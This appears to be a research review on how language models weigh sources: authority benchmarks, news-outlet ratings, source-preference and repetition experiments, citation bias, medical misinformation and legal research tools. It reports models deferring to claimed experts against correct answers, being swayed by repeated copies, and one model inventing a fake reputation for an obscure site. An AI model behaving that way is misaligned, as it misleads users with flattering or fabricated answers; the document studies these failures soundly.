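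Adding text usually lowered scores when a model had to compare several domains. Yao and colleagues suggest this is because authority differs from writing style and because long inputs distract the model. The second explanation fits the table better, since adding text did not lower scores when the models rated one domain at a time. On the close pairs, text raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 37% to 73%, so the abstract's claim that text "consistently degrades" performance is too strong.

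Models ranked players and films more accurately than websites, with best scores of 0.89 and 0.90, but reached only 0.53 on songs. The prompt for these tests defines authority as "public recognition, fame, historical significance, or widespread knowledge", so a high score shows that a model can identify which players and films are famous. Judging whom to believe is a different ability, because a famous basketball player is not generally a better source than an obscure one.

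### Popularity as a measure of authority

Search engines have long used popularity as a stand-in for reliability, which is harder to measure. According to *Credibility in Web Search Engines* (2012), they account for credibility only indirectly, through signals such as links and clicks. *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021), which describes an entry in a contest for health search software, states this assumption explicitly: "We assume that popular pages are also reliable."

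Link counts are useful because they cover far more websites than any panel of experts could rate, and they do not depend on the political views of whoever compiles them. A link is also a kind of endorsement, since someone chose to send readers to that page. *Correlation of Expert and Search Engine Rankings* (2008) describes an early study in which experts rated the quality of web pages on five popular topics, and concludes that links can be used to estimate quality.

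Across the web as a whole, however, Google researchers found almost no relation between links and accuracy. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) estimated how often websites get simple facts right, such as a person's nationality. The researchers used software to extract 2.8 billion such facts from web pages. The method started with a rough estimate of each source's accuracy, used it to estimate which facts were true, used those results to improve the accuracy estimates, and repeated the process. It also had to separate a website's errors from the software's extraction errors, which were more common.

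On 2,000 randomly chosen websites, accuracy scores and PageRank were nearly unrelated. Of the 15 popular celebrity gossip sites that Dong and colleagues examined, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but the software put them in the less accurate half of the web. The researchers also checked 100 sites with high accuracy scores by hand and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

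The two findings are compatible, because links may help separate good pages from bad ones on the same topic but be useless for comparing a gossip site with a business directory.

In the answer key of the domain-authority benchmark, the 34 social media sites have an average PageRank of 6.00, slightly above the 5.68 average of the 378 government sites, so a model that rated government sites above social media would lose points. The key also lists Spotify's website with a PageRank of 0, which is hard to believe because so many other sites link to it.

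Yao and colleagues discuss several such cases. Qwen3-32B gave a 9 to the website of the education department in Xinjiang, a region in western China, although the site's PageRank is only 2. They side with the model, because a local government office can be the definitive source in its area even if few websites link to it. They also acknowledge that a respected specialist blog may have more authority on its topic than a popular news aggregator. So a model may score low on the benchmark partly because its judgment is good.

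Even that rating of 9 is right only for some claims, such as those about what the department requires of the region's schools. None of the prompts for rating domains includes a claim. A model could therefore reproduce the PageRank order perfectly without being able to match a source to a claim.

### Filtering documents by reputation

A rough measure of reputation may still work as a first filter. Yao and colleagues tested this on 120 yes/no questions about medicine, science and current affairs, such as whether vitamin D can effectively prevent heart disease and cancer. For each question, they collected ten web pages, deliberately mixing pages with high and low PageRank. The model first scored the ten web addresses for authority, without seeing the question or the text of the pages. It then answered the question using the one, three or five highest-scoring pages.

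The filter improved every model's accuracy, by 6 to 18 percentage points depending on the model and the number of pages kept. Qwen3-32B rose from 55% to 70%, and Qwen3-14B from 58% to as much as 77%. Filtering by relevance to the question instead made four of the five models less accurate than no filter. A page that spreads a health myth can be highly relevant to a question about it.

The size of the gain depends on how Yao and colleagues built the test. They chose subjects on which little-known websites often give plausible wrong answers, and included such websites in each set of pages. Before filtering, the models scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The gain would probably be smaller on questions that well-known sites get wrong, or that only a specialist site answers properly. Each accuracy figure also has a margin of error of about eight points, because the test had only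 120 questions.

The experiment supports using reputation to remove poor sources, but the filter doesn't depend on the question, so the model would still have to decide which of the remaining pages could answer it with authority.

### Comparing models with expert ratings of news outlets

Ratings by professionals are an alternative to popularity. The company NewsGuard and the website Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) have each rated thousands of news sites against set criteria. These ratings measure reliability more directly than links do, but they still give each outlet a single score.

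In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, revised 2025), Yang and Menczer asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate 7,523 news sites from 0 to 1. The models were given only each site's domain name and could decline to rate unfamiliar sites. On the 3,077 sites that all nine rated, the Spearman correlation with expert ratings averaged 0.50. The correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.79.

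Yang and Menczer suggest that models base their ratings on descriptions of the outlets in their training data, much of which the models probably share. If so, agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent raters would be. A panel of LLM judges could all give the same wrong rating, just as several citations can trace back to one source.

Larger models declined to rate obscure sites more often, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Yang and Menczer checked 200 sites by hand and found that models sometimes rated the wrong organisation. Five of the nine models mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which has the same initials.

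Yang and Menczer tested for political bias on 2,683 sites whose audiences in the United States lean left or right, subtracting the expert rating of each site from the model's rating. Seven of the nine models favored left-leaning sites by this measure. The other two, GPT-4 and o1-mini, showed no significant bias. Every model favored right-leaning sites when the prompt told it that it was a Republican. Telling a model that it was an Independent brought its ratings closer to the experts'.

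This measure of bias takes the expert ratings as correct. The models are more biased than measured if the experts are too harsh on right-leaning outlets, and less biased if the experts are too lenient. PageRank avoids this dispute but measures something less closely related to reliability.

### Similar verdicts, different reasons?

A model can agree with experts without judging as they do. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models flagged 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rates unreliable. They did worse on reliable outlets, and the strictest model rejected 35% of them. Reliable outlets on the right were more likely to be rejected than those in the center or on the left.

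The models did nearly as well without the homepage text. Measured against NewsGuard's ratings, Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.86 with the text and 0.78 with the web address alone, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. Much of a rating therefore seems to come from what the model has already learned about the outlet, and little from the current homepage text.

Loru and colleagues also compared a team of Gemini agents with 50 non-expert volunteers. To rate 27 Italian outlets, both groups chose and ranked five of six criteria, read each outlet's homepage and up to two of its articles, and gave a verdict. Both usually ranked factual accuracy first. The agents gave more weight to whether a site discloses its owners and funding, as professional fact-checkers do, while the volunteers cared more about professional writing and manipulative language. The agents identified all the unreliable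 outlets but rejected many reliable ones. The volunteers' verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) similarly found that three models agreed closely with experts about 47 American and German outlets, but less closely with the public.

Loru and colleagues argue that models may rely on word associations and statistical patterns where people reason from context. They call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops the idea into a general theory that language models complete patterns and do not form beliefs.

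The experiment is weak evidence for a claim that broad. The agents ranked their criteria before they read any articles, so the ranking shows their stated criteria and may not show how they reached a verdict. The same is true of the volunteers, whose reasoning nobody observed directly. The volunteers were also laypeople, so the comparison cannot show how a model's reasoning differs from that of the experts it agrees with. People also rely on an outlet's name. Wilson listed the publisher's standing among the tests that ordinary readers use. All these ratings are stated preferences, and a model may rely on different sources when it answers a question.

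### Websites without a reputation

A model that relies on what it has learned about a website's name has little information when the site is new. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on rating 60 sites as low, medium or high in credibility. Half the sites were new, and the rest were established sites represented by recent articles. GPT-5.5 matched MBFC's rating 56% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. On a larger set of sites, with up to five articles from each, the match rate was 59%.

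Smaller models sometimes made up a source's reputation. Eldifrawi and colleagues asked Gemma 3 about an obscure site called Good Day Temple, which MBFC rates low. Gemma rated it medium and gave false details, describing it as a Californian charity for poor families that published annual reports and had a four-star rating from a charity evaluator.

Eldifrawi and colleagues built a system that rates websites without using their names. It checks each article against search results and looks for propaganda, political bias and misleading headlines. An article's weight is 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of years between it and the site's latest article, so older articles count for less. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, then turns the weighted results into a rating. The system matched MBFC on 92% of the same 60 sites. It had an advantage over GPT-5.5 because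 the tree was trained on MBFC's ratings of other sites. Still, the result suggests that analyzing a site's articles can make up for not knowing its reputation.

By a standard measure of importance, the share of factual articles accounted for 57% of the tree's decisions and the site's popularity for only 0.4%. This fits Dong and colleagues' finding, but the popularity grades ranged only from B+ to A+, so the tree had little variation in popularity to split on.

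Most of the system's errors involved sites with few articles, and it made none on sites with eight or more. It rated Fox News, which MBFC rates low, as highly credible because the collection held only one Fox News article, which was accurate and neutral. This is clearly a mistake in rating the outlet, but for someone deciding whether to cite that article, its accuracy would matter more than the outlet's overall score.

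## Experiments that vary the source attached to a claim

A model may rate a newspaper as more credible than a social media account and still repeat the account's version when the two disagree. To find out which sources a model follows, researchers keep the information the same and change only the name attached to it. If the model accepts a figure from the newspaper but rejects the same figure from the account, the name changed its response. A tendency to favor information because of its named source is called a *source preference*.

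An earlier study by Wan, Wallace and Klein, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), gave models web pages that took opposite sides on contentious questions. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored signs of quality that people look for, such as scientific references. Schuster, Gautam and Markert point out in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) that this study examined the evidence itself and did not test whether models find some sources more convincing than others.

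### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster and colleagues made up both the facts and the sources so that models could not rely on what they had learned in training. They took 373 fictional entities, such as people, buildings and organizations, and changed one detail at a time, such as a birth date or a headquarters. This gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting records. Each record appeared in a small table with a source above it: a government agency, a local newspaper, a social media user (such as @GrantedMortal7505) or a person with an ordinary name. The model had to choose between answers A and B.

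The researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to each answer, with and without the sources:

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

Here C is the prompt with two unlabeled tables, and C′ is the same prompt with table A attributed to one source and table B to another. The two answers' probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Suppose that without sources a model gives A a probability of 0.44 and B 0.36, with the rest on other words. Then P(A | C) is 0.44/0.80, or 0.55. If attributing A to a government agency and B to a social media user raises A's probability to 0.70, the source preference is 0.15, or 15 percentage points in the agency's favor. Schuster and colleagues averaged this preference over all the pairs, with the tables in both orders, because models often favor whichever option comes first.

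All 13 open-weight models tested (3 to 72 billion parameters) preferred a record with any source to one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals, with ordinary people and social media users about equal. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. Models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

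Nothing in the prompts could settle which record was correct, so a careful reader might have declined to answer. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it a probability of 20% or less in the version without sources. Adding the sources changed that probability little for most models.

This order is sensible for many of the questions. The agencies had names that suited the subject, such as a civil registry for a person, and a civil registry is a good source for a birth date. But the experiment included no questions about things a government has reason to hide or an individual knows best. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A model that always ranked newspapers above individuals would wrongly favor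 *Pravda*.

### Repetition reverses the order

The preference for government sources was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues paired one government record with a conflicting record from social media, then reinforced the social media record in three ways. The table shows how much each one shifted the average preference.

| Social media side | Average shift, in percentage points | Result |
|---|---|---|
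| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the record | 33.9 | All models switch to social media |
| Two accounts named above a single copy | 6.2 | Models stay with the government |
| One account, with its record shown twice | 30.0 | All models switch to social media |

The first two arrangements contain the same evidence, but only the first changed the models' choices. The third contains no more evidence than a single post but had nearly the same effect as the first. So the models responded mostly to the number of copies and hardly at all to the number of sources. They could even favor a repeated record with no source over a government record that appeared once.

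The switch in the first arrangement may be reasonable, since a second source can be a good reason to change one's mind. The switch in the third arrangement is a mistake, and it also makes false corroboration more damaging, because a search that returns several copies of one press release exposes the model to the same kind of repetition that reversed its preferences here. Telling models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but in most cases did not restore the original order of preference.

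Schuster and colleagues then tried training. They made two copies of Gemma 3 4B, one of their smallest models, and kept the first copy, the teacher, unchanged. The second copy, the student, saw each conflict both with and without a repeated table. Training pushed the student to give the answers the teacher gave without repetition:

L = 0.2 · D(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, no repeat) + 0.8 · D(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, repeat)

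D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they match. The first term preserves the model's original preferences, and the second penalizes it for changing its answer because of a repeated table. A further 200 training steps used only the first term.

The student model trained on newspapers and ordinary people as sources, and the researchers tested it on governments and social media accounts. They also added a prompt asking it to consider the sources. When the model compared a government record with one that had no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, but the preference for the government record also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. When it compared a government record with one from social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for the government record rose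 from 3.4 to 9.1.

The remedy may also lead the model to give too little weight to a second, independent source, since the trained model treated two accounts with separate tables more like two accounts sharing one table. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have worked just as well in this experiment, but copies on the web are seldom identical.

### Does the preference depend on the topic?

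A source has authority for some claims and not others, so a good test has to vary the claim as well as the source. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, did this with research papers. They gave 12 models from six providers pairs of papers with the same meaning but different wording, and labeled each paper with a real journal or conference. The model had to recommend one paper from each pair for a seminar. A venue's score is the share of its comparisons it wins, so an average venue scores 50%.

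Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health but in only 19% when they were about computer vision. They favored ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics, for papers in that field and CVPR, a computer vision conference, for papers on vision. Among shops, they chose Best Buy in 97% of its comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. The effect of subject was weaker for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover many subjects.

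This is good evidence that models do not apply one fixed ranking of sources to every subject, though topic is only part of authority. *NEJM* publishes randomized trials, opinion pieces and readers' letters under the same label, but they can support very different claims. The 19% also has a simpler possible explanation. A medical journal rarely publishes computer vision papers, so the model may have avoided a label that looked wrong without judging the journal's authority.

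There were exceptions. *Nature Human Behaviour* and the general science journal *PNAS* ranked high in every field. For computational linguistics papers, the physics and mathematics journal *Symmetry* ranked above the machine translation conference WMT. Khan and colleagues suggest that models may favor prestigious venues or lack information about some of the specialist ones.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested six models on claims that nobody in the conversation could check. One experiment attributed meaningless statements to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. In an earlier study of 24 countries, people found the scientist more credible when the statements used New Age language. The models instead favored the spiritual leader in ten of twelve tests and showed no real preference in the other two. When Guan rewrote the statements in physics vocabulary, the scientist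 came out ahead in ten of the twelve. The models matched speakers to vocabulary, which is a poor guide here because all the statements were meaningless.

In another of Guan's experiments, one villager correctly forecast the river's level 18 times over twenty weeks, and another did so 10 times. Each then endorsed other claims, and the model rated from 0 to 100 how likely each claim was to be true. The table shows how many more points a claim received when the better forecaster endorsed it.

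| Model | New river forecast | Natural cause of a village event | Spiritual cause of the same event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Guan focuses on the last column, where the forecasting record had almost no effect. The spiritual claims started near zero, which left little room for a difference. When the models answered as villagers who believed in spirits, the gap between natural and spiritual causes disappeared in Qwen but remained in the other four models that had shown it.

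The middle column is more worrying because it shows models giving weight to a source's record outside the source's expertise. On claims about natural causes, such as that a recurring fever comes from conditions in the goat pens, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave a river-forecasting record as much weight as on a new river forecast. A small bonus would be reasonable, since a good river forecaster may be a careful observer in general. Llama made the opposite mistake, giving the better forecaster no advantage even on other facts about the same river.

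### What models say and what they follow

The ratings in the previous section were stated preferences. These experiments measure *revealed preferences*, meaning which source a model follows when it answers. *Whose Facts Win?* and *In Agents We Trust* both compared the two and found that they often differed.

Schuster and colleagues asked their models questions such as "Who would you rate higher in terms of credibility?" They compared the answers with the models' choices for 15 pairings of sources, or 195 cases across the 13 models. In 139 cases the stated preference ran in the same direction as the one shown by the model's choices but was significantly stronger. In 38 cases it ran significantly the other way. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favored younger people over older ones when resolving conflicts but rated older people as more credible when asked. The models also agreed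 with one another more in their stated preferences than in their choices. Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical, was 0.77 for ratings and 0.59 for choices.

Khan and colleagues found that the match between stated and revealed rankings varied widely across models and types of source. GPT-4.1 Mini, for instance, seemed to prefer news accounts with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to accounts with more followers when choosing stories. An audit that only asks models what they think of sources may therefore misjudge how strongly they favor a source, and sometimes gets the direction wrong.

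The same study found that models handle credentials inconsistently. They could treat "K years old" and "established in year Y" as different levels of prestige, although both give the outlet's age. The only credential they used reliably was the h5-index, which measures how often other papers cite a venue's recent work. Names also affected which sources models chose. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its handle on X, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit models' tendency to have similar preferences for sources with similar names.

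Telling models not to favor any news outlet barely reduced their preference for some outlets and sometimes increased it. The test used articles on 3,855 news events, each covered by a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models favored the left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed which articles they chose. Instructions to use a particular criterion worked better. When choosing between sellers on Amazon, GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest offer 48% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritize price. The tasks differed, but it may be easier to prompt a model to consider something than to ignore it.

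### Source preference in real searches

In the two studies above, the researchers supplied the competing documents. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) instead let 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, run their own web searches for products, hotels and academic papers. Real search results differ in more than their source, so the researchers compared results that met the same requirements in the user's request. They also rotated each list so that every result appeared once in each position.

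They gave each website a rating β with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. The rating leads to a preference score:

τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν·e^(β/2))

The average website has a β of 0, and ν reflects how often comparisons end in a tie, meaning the agent picks both results or neither. For example, if a site has a β of 0.5 and ν is 2, τ is about 0.12, so the agent picks that site's results about 12 percentage points more often than the average site's.

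Across the four most common websites in each of the three areas, the models showed a significant preference or aversion in 110 of the 144 combinations of model and website. Their preferences were largely similar. For example, ten of the 12 models preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia. At least in the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

Song and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one result met one more requirement than the other. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent chose the worse result 68% of the time (the median across models and areas). When the sites were swapped, it chose the worse result 2% of the time, and when both sites were neutral, 19%.

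Swapping the sources of equally good results while leaving the text unchanged tested whether the name itself affected selection. Showing a preferred source instead of a disfavored one raised the selection rate by 19 to 65 percentage points for products and by 9 to 21 points for academic papers.

One possible cause is that models learn a source's reputation as a shortcut during training. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labeled with a made-up shop. When one shop's label was on the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time, even when the products were equally good. When the label was on the better product half the time, the models developed no preference.

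A shortcut like this is useful when information is missing. In some tests the user asked for a low price but the listings gave no price, and models justified their choice by saying that the preferred shop was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both listings weakened the preference in all five models tested, but by very different amounts. Tulu 3 8B went from choosing the preferred shop 88% of the time to 59%, while Qwen3.5-27B still chose it about 94% of the time. Qwen's preference is hard to explain as a sensible guess about missing prices. Some of the remaining preference could still be reasonable, because a shop may have other advantages that the listing leaves out, such as an easy returns policy.

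### Real and fabricated citations

Another way to vary the source is to add a citation to a claim already known to be true or false. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) does this with a benchmark of 220,564 prompts. The benchmark is called AuthorityBench, like Yao and colleagues' ranking of websites, but the two are unrelated. Its claims cover general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Half are true and half false, and each appears with a real or fabricated citation. The study also gave seven models the claims without citations.

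The main result is that adding a citation of either kind increases "hallucination" in all seven models, on average across true and false claims. The meaning of this result depends on how the benchmark measures hallucination. A small model, Qwen3-8B, reads each response along with the correct answer and the citation details, then gives a single yes-or-no label. Two human annotators agreed with each other on about 91% of a sample of 1,500 responses. But the label doesn't distinguish between denying a true claim, accepting a false one and adding an invented detail. It is also unclear how the judge treats a response that accepts the claim but questions the citation.

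The table gives the share of responses that the judge labeled as hallucinations in three of the conditions.

| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, fabricated citation | False claim, no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20% | 24% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 44% | 40% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 36% | 41% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18% | 37% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% | 16% | 19% |
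| Gemma 4 31B | 13% | 23% | 11% |

Khurana and colleagues found that adding a fabricated citation to true claims raised the rate in all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points. They also report that this was the worst condition for every model, but in their figures Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek V3.2 did worse on false claims without citations.

In Llama, Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini, fabricated citations increased errors on true claims and reduced them on false ones. Llama's errors rose by about 22 points on true claims and fell by about 14 on false ones. A model that became more suspicious of every claim with an odd citation would produce the same pattern. Khurana and colleagues interpret their results as too much deference to authority, but deference should make a model more willing to accept a true claim. Deference fits better for the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, whose errors on false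 claims also increased, though by less than five points.

Some suspicion would have been justified, because half of the citations were deliberately taken from a different field from the claim. The general knowledge claims came from Wikipedia and had no academic references, so Khurana and colleagues paired them with details of real publications in science, law and medicine. Even the "real" citations for these claims were therefore mismatched. General knowledge also had the highest hallucination rates, from 35% to 77% for true claims with fabricated citations. For legal claims, DeepSeek's rate was 7% when the citation was also legal and 36% when it came from another field. That could mean the model recognizes when a source doesn't fit the claim but handles the mismatch badly.

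The journal's prestige made almost no difference, as rates varied by less than four points between the most and least prestigious groups, with no consistent direction. Khan and colleagues did find strong preferences, but their models had to choose between two sources with equivalent content, so the name could decide the choice. Here a model saw one claim with one citation and could judge the claim from its own knowledge.

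*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) also tested sources one at a time. According to Guan, it attributed altered answers to real news sites with known reliability ratings. GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini barely distinguished reliable sites from unreliable ones, and the small differences could have been due to chance. Telling the models that they had verified the quotation through a web search did not help. So a model can clearly prefer one source to another but make little use of that preference when only one is present.

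### False medical advice in hospital notes

In *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* (*The Lancet Digital Health*), Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on false medical claims. For the test material, physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes, selected 140 pieces of misinformation from online forums, and checked a set of simulated cases. The researchers ran more than 3.4 million prompts across the models.

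With neutral prompts, the models accepted false claims 31.7% of the time. They accepted 46.1% of those in hospital notes and 8.9% of those in social media posts, according to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. One altered note advised a patient with bleeding in the esophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concludes in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that the wording of a claim influences these models more than its accuracy does.

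The comparison between hospital notes and social media can't establish that, because the two sets contained different claims. The forum posts included well-known myths and some bizarre ones, such as a rectal garlic remedy, and the models may have seen people debunk them online. The false hospital advice was new and often sounded harmless. Science-Based Medicine describes the same claims moving from one format to the other, but the physicians collected the forum myths and wrote the hospital errors separately. The simulated cases were clinical, like the hospital notes, but they also had a low acceptance rate. A fair test would put the cold-milk advice in both a discharge note and a forum post.

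The study did keep the claims fixed in another comparison, which presented each one again in ten styles of bad argument, including an appeal to authority. Saying that a senior clinician endorsed the claim raised acceptance only slightly, from 32% to 35%, while saying that many people believed it lowered acceptance to 12%. But in the examples that Science-Based Medicine gives, the question also changed. The neutral prompt asks whether the recommendation contains anything incorrect, and the authority prompt asks whether the statement is correct. A model inclined to say yes would accept more false claims under the second wording.

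In another version, quoted in Khaleej Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), the users describe themselves as senior clinicians. A model that agrees may be deferring to expertise or just agreeing with the user regardless of expertise. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) separates these explanations by attributing the same wrong answer either to a verified expert source or to a user who claims to be an expert.

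The results also varied greatly by model. GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, accepted 10.6% of the false claims, according to Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements*, while Gemma 3 4B accepted about 64%. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* reports that models with extra medical training did worse than general ones.

*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* provides a cleaner comparison by giving five models the same wrong diagnosis twice, once as a plain suggestion and once with a specialist's endorsement. The endorsement multiplied the odds that a model followed the wrong diagnosis by 2.92. A model that followed the plain suggestion 25% of the time, for example, would follow the endorsed one about 49% of the time. With the endorsement, only 35.5% of the models' diagnoses were correct, and the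 models expressed about as much confidence in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

### When deference is reasonable

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematical, legal and medical reasoning. Across 11 models, a wrong answer misled the models more often when the person endorsing it was described as more expert. The paper calls this authority bias. But experts are right more often than novices, so a model that gave both the same weight would ignore useful information.

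Whether a model should defer to a source depends on how reliable the source is and what probabilities the model already gives the possible answers. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and a model gives A a probability of 70% and each of the others 10%. A source that is right 90% of the time says the answer is B. If the source's mistakes are random and unrelated to the model's own, Bayes' rule gives B a probability of 75%, so the model should switch. If the model had started by giving A 97% and each of the others 1%, it should stay with A, which would have a probability of about 77% after the source's answer is taken into account.

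*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) varied a source's stated reliability and measured how often models followed its wrong answer. As stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, the share of wrong answers followed rose from 1% to 59% for a Gemma model and from 3% to 20% for a Claude model. It stayed between 7% and 10% for a GPT model and between 26% and 28% for a Qwen model. Gemma's high rate at 90% may reflect proper use of the reliability information. Qwen's behavior is harder to defend, because it followed a source described as usually wrong about as often as one described as usually right.

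In most of these tests, the expert was always wrong. A model that ignored every expert would get a perfect score, but it would be a poor assistant to someone whose doctor had given them good advice. In a fairer test, a source that claims to be right 90% of the time would be right that often, and the scoring would count both the correct answers a model gains by listening to the source and the ones it loses.

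Deference to a source is easier to call a mistake when the model has information that should outweigh the source's name. The agents in *Source Preference in the Wild* could see that the worse product failed to meet a requirement, but they often chose it anyway. By contrast, the models in Schuster and colleagues' study had no other information when they favored a civil registry over a stranger as the source for a birth date, and most people would have made the same choice.

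## Tests against the rules of law: rank, jurisdiction and whether a source is in force

In the experiments on source preference, it was often unclear whether a model was wrong to follow one source over another. Mistakes are easier to identify in law, because legal rules determine which courts bind which others, where a statute applies and when it stops applying.

### Commercial research tools in 2024

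*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three research tools sold to American lawyers. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research draw on large databases of cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by its publisher's lawyers. Between March and May 2024, the researchers put 202 preregistered questions to each tool. About a third of the questions depended on place or date, such as those about disagreements between appeals courts or cases that later courts had overruled.

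The researchers graded the answers by hand and failed any that were wrong or whose citations did not properly support them. Citing a case from the wrong jurisdiction counted as a failure even if the tool had described the case accurately, so the standard is close to claim-authority warrant. They call all these failures hallucinations, so the term covers much more than invented cases.

More than one in six answers from Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI failed, as did one in three from Westlaw's tool. Some of these failures involved sources that did not apply because they came from the wrong jurisdiction or court, concerned the wrong statute or were no longer good law. Such sources contributed to 38% of the failures for Lexis+ AI, 34% for Ask Practical Law AI and 23% for Westlaw's tool, or roughly 6% to 8% of each tool's answers.

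Some of the errors contradicted the ranking of courts. Westlaw's tool described the Nebraska Supreme Court as having reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. It also attributed a ruling by a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to the full court, which had overruled the panel. Lexis+ AI treated a question of employment law as unsettled in the Eleventh Circuit because older lower-court decisions conflicted with the appeals court's latest ruling.

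Other answers presented overruled cases as good law. In *Arturo D.*, California's highest court had let police search a car for a driver's missing documents without a warrant. Lexis+ AI stated that rule and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled it. Ask Practical Law AI stated that the "undue burden" standard still governs abortion regulations, although the Supreme Court abandoned it in 2022. All three articles it cited discuss the change, and one has "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

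Checking the status of the cited document would not catch every such error. In a trial run, Lexis+ AI took its account of the undue burden standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. That standard was no longer good law, but no court had overruled *Reynolds* itself, and Lexis's citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each case, gave it a positive mark.

Filtering out flagged cases can also hide an error. Westlaw's tool stated a rule from a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point, but cited no source for it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the text and leaves out any that Westlaw's citator has flagged. The reader then sees the rule without the link that would show it is outdated.

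A correct grade can go out of date. One answer from Ask Practical Law AI was that someone under a domestic-violence restraining order can be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit. The researchers marked this wrong because the Fifth Circuit had struck down the federal ban on possession in such cases. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, so the same answer would have been right a few weeks after the test.

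These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the companies have changed their tools and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test. The researchers also chose difficult questions, so the failure rates do not measure how often lawyers encountered such errors in ordinary work.

### Scoring the strength of citations

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) compared three newer legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers who used no generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 research questions with model answers and expected citations. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing who had produced it. Accuracy made up 50% of the total score, authoritativeness 40% and presentation 10%.

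The graders scored authoritativeness from 0 to 3:

| Score | What the response cites |
|---|---|
| 3 | All the expected sources, with at most minor errors of form |
| 2 | Relevant but weaker sources, such as a lower court's decision when a higher court had also ruled, a case from a non-binding jurisdiction, a draft bill, or amended or superseded law |
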